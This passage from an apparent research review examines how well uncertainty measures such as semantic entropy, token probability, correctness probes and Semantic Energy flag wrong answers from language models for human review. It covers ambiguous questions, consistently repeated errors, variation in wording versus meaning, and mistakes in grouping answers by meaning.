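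| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse on questions with several right answers, because even a model that has learned them all divides its probability among them, as in the desert animals example. Semantic entropy's performance fell almost as much as mean token entropy's, so pooling different wordings of the same answer didn't solve the problem.

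Unclear questions had the opposite effect. The models almost always answered one interpretation of the question without requesting clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on ordinary wrong answers.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a formal account of why several valid answers cause trouble. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution, both over meanings. The model's expected loss splits into two parts:

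$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

CE is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the variety among true answers, which they count as aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and they count it as epistemic uncertainty.

If a question has only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the second term is the negative log-probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large gap, because no answer can have a high probability. Low entropy usually means a small gap if the model is accurate on average. This explains why entropy does well on standard trivia tests.

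The guarantee no longer holds when the true distribution may be spread out. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If both are correct and equally common, the model matches the truth and the gap is zero. If only one is correct, the gap is 1 bit. The model's distribution is the same either way, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues show that for any predicted distribution over $K$ answers, one possible truth makes the gap zero and another makes it at least $\log K$. Ensembles have the same problem. If each member is certain of a different valid answer, the mutual information is at its maximum, even though the average of their predictions may match the truth exactly.

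To test this, they built datasets with estimated true distributions. For a question about one essential component of the fire triangle, for example, they counted how often heat, fuel and oxygen each appeared with the subject in text, and gave the three answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Existing uncertainty scores were close to random at estimating the gap.

That result matters less for escalation than it first appears to. A model that always answered "heat" would be infinitely far from the true distribution by this measure, even though all its answers would be right and none would need review. Goloburda and colleagues measured errors directly and found a large drop in performance, but the scores still ranked answers much better than chance.

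### Correcting for ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts the scores, a system could try to detect it and adjust for it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) did this for question answering in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They first confirmed that high semantic entropy went with more errors on clear questions, while the error rate varied much less with entropy on ambiguous ones. They then trained one small network to estimate a question's ambiguity and others to predict errors from this estimate and the uncertainty score.

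Their example is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error, and adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this to 0.0%. The predicted chance of error was 1.2% for the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer. The estimated probability of ambiguity was 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for the sonnet, a rather small difference to justify lowering the Pac-Man prediction so much.

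The table gives the PRR for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the network either had no information about ambiguity, used its own estimate, or received the labels from the dataset:

| Score and dataset | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
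| Sequence probability, AmbigQA | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
| Sequence probability, TriviaQA | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| Mutual information from repeated prompts, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Ambiguity information usually helped, but the last row suggests that ambiguity was not the whole reason. The labels did not improve the mutual-information score's PRR, while the estimate nearly tripled it. If the gain came only from knowing about ambiguity, the labels should have helped at least as much. The estimator learns from several other uncertainty scores, so its estimate probably reflects evidence of error that has little to do with ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their network settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they report results, so those results may be inflated.

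The columns with labels are the cleaner test. In them, semantic entropy gained 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA but still did worse than sequence probability on both datasets.

### Agreement without truth

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in every sample. All the samples fall into one equivalence class, so that class has probability 1 and the semantic entropy is $-1 \cdot \log_2 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value. *Position* calls such cases "confident hallucinations". Drawing more samples hardly helps. If the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, a hundred samples may include one that differs, but the entropy will still be close to zero.

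Farquhar and colleagues had said that semantic entropy was not meant for these errors. An escalation system can't exclude them from its scope, because it can't identify in advance which kind of error a model has made.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds to see how well different detectors handle each. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer. For every model and dataset they made one test set in which all the errors were consistent and another in which all were inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors in both. The average AUROCs over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets were:

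| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The below-chance result follows from the definition of AUROC. When every wrong answer has a disagreement score of zero, a wrong answer can tie with a right answer but never score higher. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and it falls below 0.5 if any right answer shows some disagreement. Token probability did only slightly better than chance. A model that keeps giving the same answer usually gives it a high probability, so measuring uncertainty over tokens instead of meanings doesn't remove the problem.

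A model can make a consistent error because it has learned something false, but it can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put a paragraph in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in another, two students discuss a test. Some answers became wrong, although the questions were the same.

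The researchers measured certainty by first-token probability, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, over a larger set of prompts. These percentages cover only errors that the added text induced on questions the model could answer, so they don't show how common high-certainty errors are in ordinary use.

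Errors made with high certainty recurred under both paragraphs more often than chance would predict. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, the two sets of these errors overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the thresholds less reliable. In one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. An operator who kept the old threshold after switching models would have missed many more errors.

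### Using raw logits to separate confident answers

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to break the ties among questions with zero semantic entropy. Before a language model computes token probabilities, it gives each token a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{z(w)}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two candidate tokens with logits of 12 and 7 get probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do two with logits of 22 and 17. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities, contains useful information, because earlier work had found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data.

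Their method samples answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then scores a class $C$ by the logits of the tokens that the model produced:

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} z\big(y^{(i)}_t\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$. The name comes from physics, where systems tend towards states of low energy. A lower value means less uncertainty. If all the answers are in one class, the score is simply minus the average logit, so two such questions can get different scores. With one-token answers, the logits in the example would give −12 and −22.

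Ma and colleagues compared the two methods on a Chinese dataset, CSQA, and on TriviaQA:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Semantic Energy (AUROC) | Semantic Energy, questions with one class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

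Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the questions in the last column, because it is zero for all of them. Logits therefore contain some evidence about consistent errors, but not much. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not force the overall level of the logits to reflect how familiar a question is, and whether the level does reflect this has to be checked for each model.

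The Semantic Energy paper compared its method only with semantic entropy, although sequence probability could also break the ties. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested all three. On TriviaQA, Semantic Energy had a PRR of 0.754, compared with 0.738 for sequence probability and 0.641 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA, which mixes ambiguous and clear questions, Semantic Energy did worst at 0.392, compared with 0.483 for sequence probability and 0.421 for semantic entropy. Sequence probability therefore achieved most of Semantic Energy's gain over semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and the AmbigQA result gives no sign that Semantic Energy handles valid variation better.

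### Adding a correctness probe

A more direct remedy is a correctness probe, the same kind of classifier as the accuracy probes Kossen and colleagues tested. Phillips and colleagues trained one on the model's hidden state just before it starts to answer, and used logistic regression to combine the probe's prediction with an entropy score.

They developed the method after finding that the reliability of semantic entropy depends on the model. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, many questions had almost no semantic entropy, and these included both right and wrong answers. The probe gave different scores to questions within this group, and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

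| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination helped Qwen and Gemma but was worse than semantic entropy alone for Llama and Ministral. Across all three datasets, two of them medical, it raised AUROC in five of twelve cases and lowered it in seven. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so most of these differences are within the margin of error. Still, the results don't support the paper's general conclusion that adding a probe improves on entropy, at least for semantic entropy.

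The argument is stronger for a score from a single answer. Adding the probe to the average negative log-probability raised the AUROC in ten of twelve cases. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.632 to 0.888, but the probe alone also reached 0.888, so the log-probability added nothing there.

Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely each system kept to target error rates from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on biomedical questions, where entropy scores had failed to bring the error rate down to 15% at useful coverage, adding the probe lowered the achievable error rate. However, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap between the target and actual error rates in five of the twelve cases and increased it in the other seven.

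### What a judge or probe has to know

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that these alternatives only shift the problem to the adequacy judge, which has to determine whether an answer is true. Semantic entropy only needs software that recognises when two answers mean the same thing. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia and the judge makes the same mistake, PROBAR is 1, which indicates complete confidence. The judge for the AmbigQA questions had to rely on its own memory, and Ilia and Aziz did not check its decisions against human labels. On the passage questions, where it could read the source, the judge agreed with people on about 76% of the sampled answers.

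A probe depends on labels instead. Phillips and colleagues used 700 training questions per dataset, with answers graded by a language model. The probe may also learn little from these labels. On one of the medical datasets, Ministral's probe had an AUROC of only 0.569, and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Tan and colleagues found a further loss when the probe was trained on another dataset. All these tests used short answers.

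Checking answers with a second model can help if the two models make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined this probe with the original one. On consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training questions came from the other dataset. The 9.6% figure probably understates the risk, because a model may accept a wrong answer that it wouldn't have produced itself.

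The second model also contributed most when it was the stronger of the two. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with the original probe. This is good evidence that outside knowledge helps, but the method requires the large model to read every answer, including those the system would otherwise release unchecked.

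Ilia and Aziz suggest that the two measures could complement each other. When semantic entropy is high, many adequate answers would indicate that the question has several good answers, while few would indicate that the model is ignorant. By the same logic, low semantic entropy with few adequate answers would indicate a consistent error, provided that the judge doesn't make the same error. A score of the model's own uncertainty is not designed to flag outputs that are harmful for reasons other than ignorance, though a judge's definition of adequacy could exclude some of them, such as toxic text.

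## How much next-word uncertainty is choice of wording?

Token entropy includes uncertainty about both wording and meaning, but the chain rule doesn't determine how large either part is. The usual argument for the objection is an example, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) again uses the capital of France. How much wording matters for a review queue depends on how much the wording varies when the meaning stays the same.

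Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so if people word the same fact in many ways, a well-trained model should spread its probability over those wordings even when it has no uncertainty about the fact itself. A wide spread needs another explanation when people mostly use one wording.

### What to say and how to say it

Production variability is how much people's utterances differ when they respond to the same context. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, trace it to two sources. People may want to say different things, as when one person answers "How is your day?" with "Fantastic, thank you!" and another with "I asked you first". They may also express the same thing in different words. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) lists more sources, including ambiguous input, errors and personal perspective, but also treats the final choice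 of words as a separate source.

When people name a picture, differences in wording are easy to separate from disagreement about what the object is. Suppose ten people name a picture of a sofa, and five say "sofa", four say "couch" and one says "bench". The entropy over names is 1.36 bits. Counting "sofa" and "couch" as one answer leaves 0.47 bits, which come from the person who misidentified the object. The other 0.89 bits, about two thirds of the total, come from choice of wording. We couldn't work out this split from knowing only that half the people said "sofa", because the other half might all have misidentified the object.

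Most writing tasks don't come with a picture that fixes the meaning, but some constrain it more than others. Giulianelli and colleagues compared four tasks for which several people had responded to each input. They took pairs of responses to the same input and measured how far apart they were in three ways. The lexical distance is the share of words, or of short word sequences, that the two texts don't have in common. The syntactic distance does the same with parts of speech. The semantic distance compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are meant to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. They then computed the same distances between ten samples from a language model, using a different model for each task:

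| Task | Human responses | Variation among people | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 500 sentences, 10 translations each | Low | Varied far too little |
| Simplifying sentences | 2,000 sentences, 10 versions each | Low, though higher in syntax than translation | Varied somewhat too little |
| Writing stories from a prompt | 759 prompts, at least 5 stories each | Low in syntax, high in words and content | Varied moderately too much |
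| Replying in a dialogue | 1,028 conversations, 5 replies each | Highest on all three distances | Varied moderately too much |

People varied least on tasks that fix the content. Giulianelli and colleagues also split the human responses into two groups and compared them. The groups agreed more closely on meaning than on form for translation and simplification, while the reverse was true for stories. The distances for meaning and form have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people vary mostly in wording when they translate and mostly in content when they write stories.

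The models did not reproduce this pattern well. One English sentence said that several companies had "reacted cautiously" on hiring. Ten translators rendered the phrase in six ways, including "vorsichtig reagiert", "zurückhaltend reagiert" and "reagierten verhalten". All ten samples from the translation model contained "vorsichtig reagiert". The translators' choices have an entropy of 2.2 to 2.5 bits, depending on how many chose each rendering, while the model's samples have zero entropy for this phrase. A sentence with three phrases that each allow six renderings has up to 216 wordings, and if the choices are independent, their entropies add.

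The example comes from the model's worst cases, and the six renderings are not perfect synonyms, since "mit Vorsichtsmaßnahmen reagiert" refers to taking precautions. The developers also trained this model with label smoothing, which is known to distort a model's samples. Even so, the overall result for translation counts against the objection. Translation is the task where people vary mostly in wording, and the model varied much less than they did, so harmless rewording is unlikely to have added much to its uncertainty.

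In dialogue, DialoGPT's excess variation was often in content. When one speaker said "I've got a business call that I really need to take", the people all wrote short replies of agreement, such as "Sure! Go ahead." DialoGPT mostly produced longer statements, some of which made little sense, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". A reviewer would want to see replies like that, so this kind of uncertainty is useful for escalation.

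The models date from 2023 or earlier. The way the datasets were built affects the comparison, because some of the people who wrote dialogue replies had to supply up to three each and may have made them different on purpose. The distances also can't separate differences in the writers' goals from differences in how they worded the same goal. Giulianelli and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Guessing the next word

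Token entropy is measured at a single position in a text, so asking people for the next word is a closer test. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 short English passages from news, fiction and science. Cutting the passages off after every word gives 2,687 contexts, and the corpus includes next-word suggestions from about 40 people for each. The shares of people who gave each word form a distribution to compare with a model's.

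The comparison uses total variation distance. For a context $c$ and two distributions $p$ and $q$ over words,

$$\mathrm{TVD}_c(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w} \big|p(w \mid c) - q(w \mid c)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between two next-word distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Synonyms count as different words. If half the people continue "She sat down on the" with "sofa" and half with "couch", a model that always outputs "sofa" is at a distance of 0.5 from them, even though both words mean the same thing here.

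Averaged over contexts, the distances from people were:

| Compared with people | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people from the same group | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 trained further on passages from the corpus | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

For the first row, Ilia and Aziz split the responses to each context into two halves of about 20 people each. With so few people, the two distributions would differ by chance even if everyone had the same habits. The 0.42 is therefore the distance that a perfect imitation of the population would show in samples of that size. GPT-2's distance was 0.22 greater. When Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, they had to replace about 60% before its distances looked like those between people.

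GPT-2 did well where the context left little choice, for example when the next word had to complete a verb and its preposition. It did worst where people's answers varied most. Further training on similar passages didn't help, and neither did using a much larger model, so neither the type of text nor the model's size seems to explain the gap.

Ilia and Aziz automatically grouped words with similar meanings and added up the probabilities in each group. This should have removed most of the mismatch if it came mainly from synonyms, but the models showed much the same pattern as before. The grouping made mistakes and was done on isolated words, but the result suggests that the models and the people often differed in what they expected to come next as well as in how they would word it.

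Total variation distance doesn't show whether a model varies too much or too little. The distance is 0.75 for a model that always gives a word a quarter of the people chose, and also for one that spreads three quarters of its probability over words nobody used. We therefore can't tell from ChatGPT's result alone which happened. Ilia and Aziz conclude that training on human feedback makes models worse at reproducing human variety, and later work on this training mostly points to too little variety.

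### How post-training changes the variety

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to follow instructions and produce the kinds of answers they want. These later stages are called post-training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tracked OLMo, a family of open models, through these stages as it continued stories from *The New Yorker*. Before post-training, OLMo's writing style varied about six times as much from story to story as style did among human authors. After training on example responses, it varied 85% as much as among human authors. After the later stages, which used preferences between responses and tasks with checkable answers, it varied 50% to 55% as much.

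The older finding that models vary too much when they write stories therefore fits OLMo before post-training but not after it. As the variety fell, the model's styles moved further from human ones, with the measured distance rising from 0.24 to 0.41 after the first stage of post-training and then to a little over 0.5.

Post-training also makes content less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories that begin "Once upon a time", labelled each story by its content, and computed the entropy over the labels. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base models. Among the tuned models, larger ones usually wrote less varied stories.

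So post-training can reduce both parts of token entropy, and the wording share could rise or fall. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) collects studies with conflicting results. Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning tended to make vocabulary more varied but grammar and meaning less varied. Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences wrote code with less varied words and syntax but a wider range of valid behavior, mainly because more of the programs were valid. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data used earlier in training.

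A model can also produce more varied text than it usually does. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching material that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt asking for diversity. The diversity prompt lowered the overlap in word sequences between outputs by 34% and their similarity in meaning, measured by embeddings, by 28%. It enlarged the vocabulary but hardly changed the mix of instructional forms. Part of the entropy at a given token therefore depends on how the operator phrases the instructions, so changing the prompt may shift the uncertainty scores even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

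Narrower wording helps escalation because it removes variation that is uninformative to a reviewer. Narrower content is harmless if the model settles on a right answer, but if it settles on a wrong one, it makes the same error consistently, with low entropy in both wording and content.

### What speakers choose among paraphrases

Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) came closer than the next-word study or the comparison of four tasks to holding a speaker's meaning fixed while the wording varied. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, they built two sets of alternatives for the same half-finished sentence. One example begins "My boss confirmed" and continues "that we were absolutely crazy".

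Goal-directed alternatives keep the speaker's meaning and change the wording, as in "we were wildly off the mark" or "that our decision made no sense at all". They represent the options of a speaker who has already decided what to say. Goal-agnostic alternatives are any continuations that make sense at that point, such as "that the meeting has been rescheduled", and represent the expectations of a listener who doesn't yet know what the speaker will say.

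The real sentences came from Switchboard, a collection of English telephone conversations. Utting and colleagues split each sentence after its main verb and had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of the remainder. GPT-4o also wrote thirty free continuations: ten without the earlier conversation, ten with only the previous utterance, and ten with everything that came before. In response to a separate prompt, GPT-4o judged which continuations were paraphrases of the speaker's words. The researchers dropped failed paraphrases and put any free continuation that expressed the speaker's meaning in both sets. This left 309 sentences. They then sampled generated continuations that matched the human ones in length and in how evenly information was spread across the sentence.

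GPT-2 supplied the surprisal of each continuation, which is its sequence log-probability with the sign reversed. The continuation with the lowest surprisal is therefore the one GPT-2 considers most probable. The table shows how often that was the one the speaker had actually said:

| Alternatives | Speaker's words had the lowest surprisal | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with the same goal | 53.4% | 16.5% |
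| All plausible continuations | 15.2% | 7.2% |

The chance levels differ because the sets differ in size. Without the matching step, the figures were 47.6% compared with 9.3% for paraphrases, and 10.7% compared with 3.3% for all continuations. Length predicted the choice among paraphrases much less well, since the speaker's version was the shortest only 28.6% of the time.

A second analysis compared the speaker's words with one alternative at a time. Among paraphrases, the odds that a continuation was the speaker's were about 8 times higher when its surprisal was one standard deviation lower. Among all plausible continuations, they were about 1.4 times higher. Surprisal therefore predicted how people would say something far better than what they would say.

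Utting and colleagues take this as evidence that surprisal reflects the speaker's effort. One account they draw on holds that common word sequences are well-practised routines that take little effort, while unusual ones require the speaker to override the routine. They don't discuss uncertainty scores for model answers. But if GPT-2's probabilities track ease of wording in people's speech, one can infer that the token probabilities of an answer partly reflect how easy its content is to put into words. Sending the answers with the lowest log-probability to review first would then put a correct answer in an unusual phrasing ahead of a wrong answer in a stock phrase.

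This effect should be weaker when a model chooses its own wording, because ordinary decoding favours probable wordings. It should be stronger when the prompt requires an unusual format or style, or when one model scores text that a person or another model wrote.

The study covers only a few hundred English sentences and one kind of choice point, the position after the main verb. Language models supplied both the alternatives and the scores, so the alternatives may not be the ones the speakers had in mind. Some of the difference between the paraphrases and the free continuations may also come from how GPT-4o wrote them. It had to make all ten paraphrases differ from each other, which probably pushed it towards less common phrasings, and the speaker's own words can easily score better than an unusual paraphrase. The free continuations had no such requirement. Length can't explain the result,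 though, since the speakers' continuations tended to be slightly longer than the paraphrases.

In the same data, only a small proportion of the free continuations expressed what the speaker went on to say, although the proportion rose when GPT-4o saw more of the conversation. Most of the uncertainty at this point in a telephone call therefore seems to be about what the speaker will say, and relatively little about how they will word it. By contrast, nearly every sensible reply to a factual question such as "What is the capital of France?" has the same goal, and if a model knows the answer, most of its remaining uncertainty is about wording. So the objection to token entropy should be strongest in question answering with free-form replies, the setting in which Kuhn and colleagues raised it.

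### Paraphrases need not be equally probable

The entropy of wording can be low even when there are many paraphrases, because it also depends on how probable each one is. Six equally likely paraphrases have an entropy of 2.58 bits. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, the entropy is only 0.70 bits. Utting and colleagues found a preference for low-surprisal paraphrases, which suggests that real choices are often uneven in this way. Even if a language has hundreds of ways to state a fact, its speakers and the models that learn from them may nearly always use a few.

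Two paraphrases can also differ in probability because they differ in meaning, not just style. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can use different words and structures. In practice, people accept looser matches. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a paraphrase only has to keep the gist, so two paraphrases may convey different amounts of information, and there is no reason to expect a model to assign them equal probability. "We were absolutely crazy" is stronger than "our decision made no sense at all", so some of the difference in their probabilities may come from what they claim.

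That paper defends using summed surprisal to compare how well models have learned different languages, partly with evidence about wording. It compared English sentences with two independent German translations of each, and also with sets containing only the more probable or only the less probable translation of each sentence. The English text had lower total surprisal than every German set. But the comparison was stable only with about 500 sentences or more, and with 1 to 100 sentences the ranking could change from one sample to the next.

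Averaging over hundreds of sentences is fine for judging a model, but an escalation system judges one output at a time, so it can't average out the quirks of a particular sentence. This is a reason to be careful when comparing the log-probabilities of individual answers. Comparing translations doesn't show how large the effect of wording is within one language, though, because translations differ in other ways too.

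The split between wording and meaning depends on how strictly one defines "the same meaning." If "sofa" and "couch" count as one answer, wording accounts for 0.89 of the 1.36 bits of entropy in the picture-naming example. A furniture dealer who distinguishes between them would count all 1.36 bits as disagreement in meaning.

### What it would take to measure the share

No published work seems to measure how much of a language model's token entropy comes from choice of wording, but several recent papers measure something close to it.

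In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) converted a model's next-token entropy at each position into an effective number of candidates, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The results clustered near whole numbers, mainly 1 to 5 and 10, because models often divide their probability almost evenly among a few tokens. Instruction tuning generally made even splits among up to five candidates more common, so it doesn't simply push all the probability onto one token.

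Many of the ten-way splits were between the digits 0 to 9, in places such as ID numbers, dates and web addresses. An even split among ten digits has 3.32 bits of entropy, and none of it comes from choice of wording, because changing a digit changes the content. The smaller splits are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe them as branches between plausible continuations, but they don't distinguish synonyms from conflicting claims.

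Differences between types of token are another clue. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined five models, including Qwen3-32B and two Gemma 4 models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Word-like tokens had lower average certainty than digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting in all five models and on all four measures of certainty, one of which was based on entropy. When a word consisted of several tokens, the models were more certain of the later ones than of the first, since the first largely determines the rest.

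An answer that explains its reasoning in prose will therefore tend to look less certain than one that consists mostly of equations, even if both are equally likely to be right. This difference can distort a ranking of outputs. But words can express ideas as well as style, so the lower certainty on words doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty comes from choice of wording. Removing the more predictable pieces of words from the average did not consistently improve the score, so correcting for the form of the text evidently takes more than dropping a few tokens.

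*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) separates out the uncertainty due to the wording of the question. It gives a model the same question in several phrasings and splits the total uncertainty into a part due to the phrasing and a part that remains, on average, within each phrasing. This shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt, but it doesn't measure how many ways the model might word the answer.

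*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) comes closest to a suitable method. It starts from a list of candidate phrases, multiplies the token probabilities in each phrase to get the phrase's probability, and adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. It also records how much probability lies outside the listed meanings. The phrase probabilities within each meaning would give the entropy of wording if the list covered most of what the model might say, which is realistic for a one-word answer but not for a paragraph.

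The share of entropy due to wording could be estimated without a list by sampling answers and subtracting their semantic entropy from their string entropy. In the invented example about Australia's capital, wording made up 1.15 of the 2.45 bits, or 47%. Experiments that compare the two entropies already collect the necessary answers and probabilities, but their papers usually report only how well each score detects errors. The estimate would depend on the software that groups the answers, because when it fails to match two equivalent answers, some of the entropy due to wording is counted as meaning.

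## Can software count meanings reliably?

Semantic entropy counts two answers as the same only if the software puts them in the same group. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two grouping errors. A false split separates answers that mean the same thing, which raises the entropy and may send a correct answer to a reviewer. A false merge combines answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the entropy and may hide an error. If ten answers all say Canberra and the software puts one in a group of its own, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. If five say Canberra and five say Sydney and the software merges them, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

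### How often the groups are wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the type of answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that an entailment model grouped 94% of audited short answers correctly. Most of the errors wrongly separated long-winded refusals, such as replies that begin "I am not sure, but". These errors cause unnecessary reviews but don't hide false claims.

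In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used a harder test. GPT-4o-mini gave 100 answers to each of 131 questions that have several right answers, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. Where the person found several meanings, an entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini, when used to group the answers, agreed on 84%. Where all the answers meant the same thing, the figures were 89% and 80%. Agreement of 80% is worse than it sounds, because software that separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest is still right about 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, but counts two meanings instead of one. In the gynaecology examination study, specialists found the grouping entirely right for only 30% of the questions.

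For very short answers, where the wording hardly varies, software that compares meanings may do more harm than good. *Anchor and Check* (2026) normally counts two answers as the same only if their text matches after minor clean-up. Replacing this rule with a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based score on two trivia datasets, by 0.011 to 0.026. In a sample of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly different answers. The result applies to only one small model.

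### Comparing answers and combining the comparisons

In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues separated semantic uncertainty scores into two steps. A comparison rates how alike each pair of answers is, which fills a table $S$ with one entry per pair. An aggregation $F$ then turns the table into a single score:

$$U = F(S), \qquad S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy compares answers with a two-way entailment test, then aggregates the results by grouping the answers and computing entropy over the groups. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have kept inventing new aggregation methods while borrowing comparison methods from models built for other purposes. They tested these comparison methods on pairs of answers whose relation they already knew. The last column gives the average score from an encoder they trained themselves.

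| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Borrowed comparison | Its average score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | No | Model's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and the longest right answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
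| A right answer in a full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| The same pairs as in the previous row | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The third row covers pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The 0.29 is an average over 1,000 such pairs and combines the entailment probabilities in both directions. The longer answer should entail the shorter one, and if the model always gave that direction a probability near 1, the average would be at least about 0.5. So the model must often fail in this easier direction too, perhaps because a bare name is unlike the sentences it was trained on.

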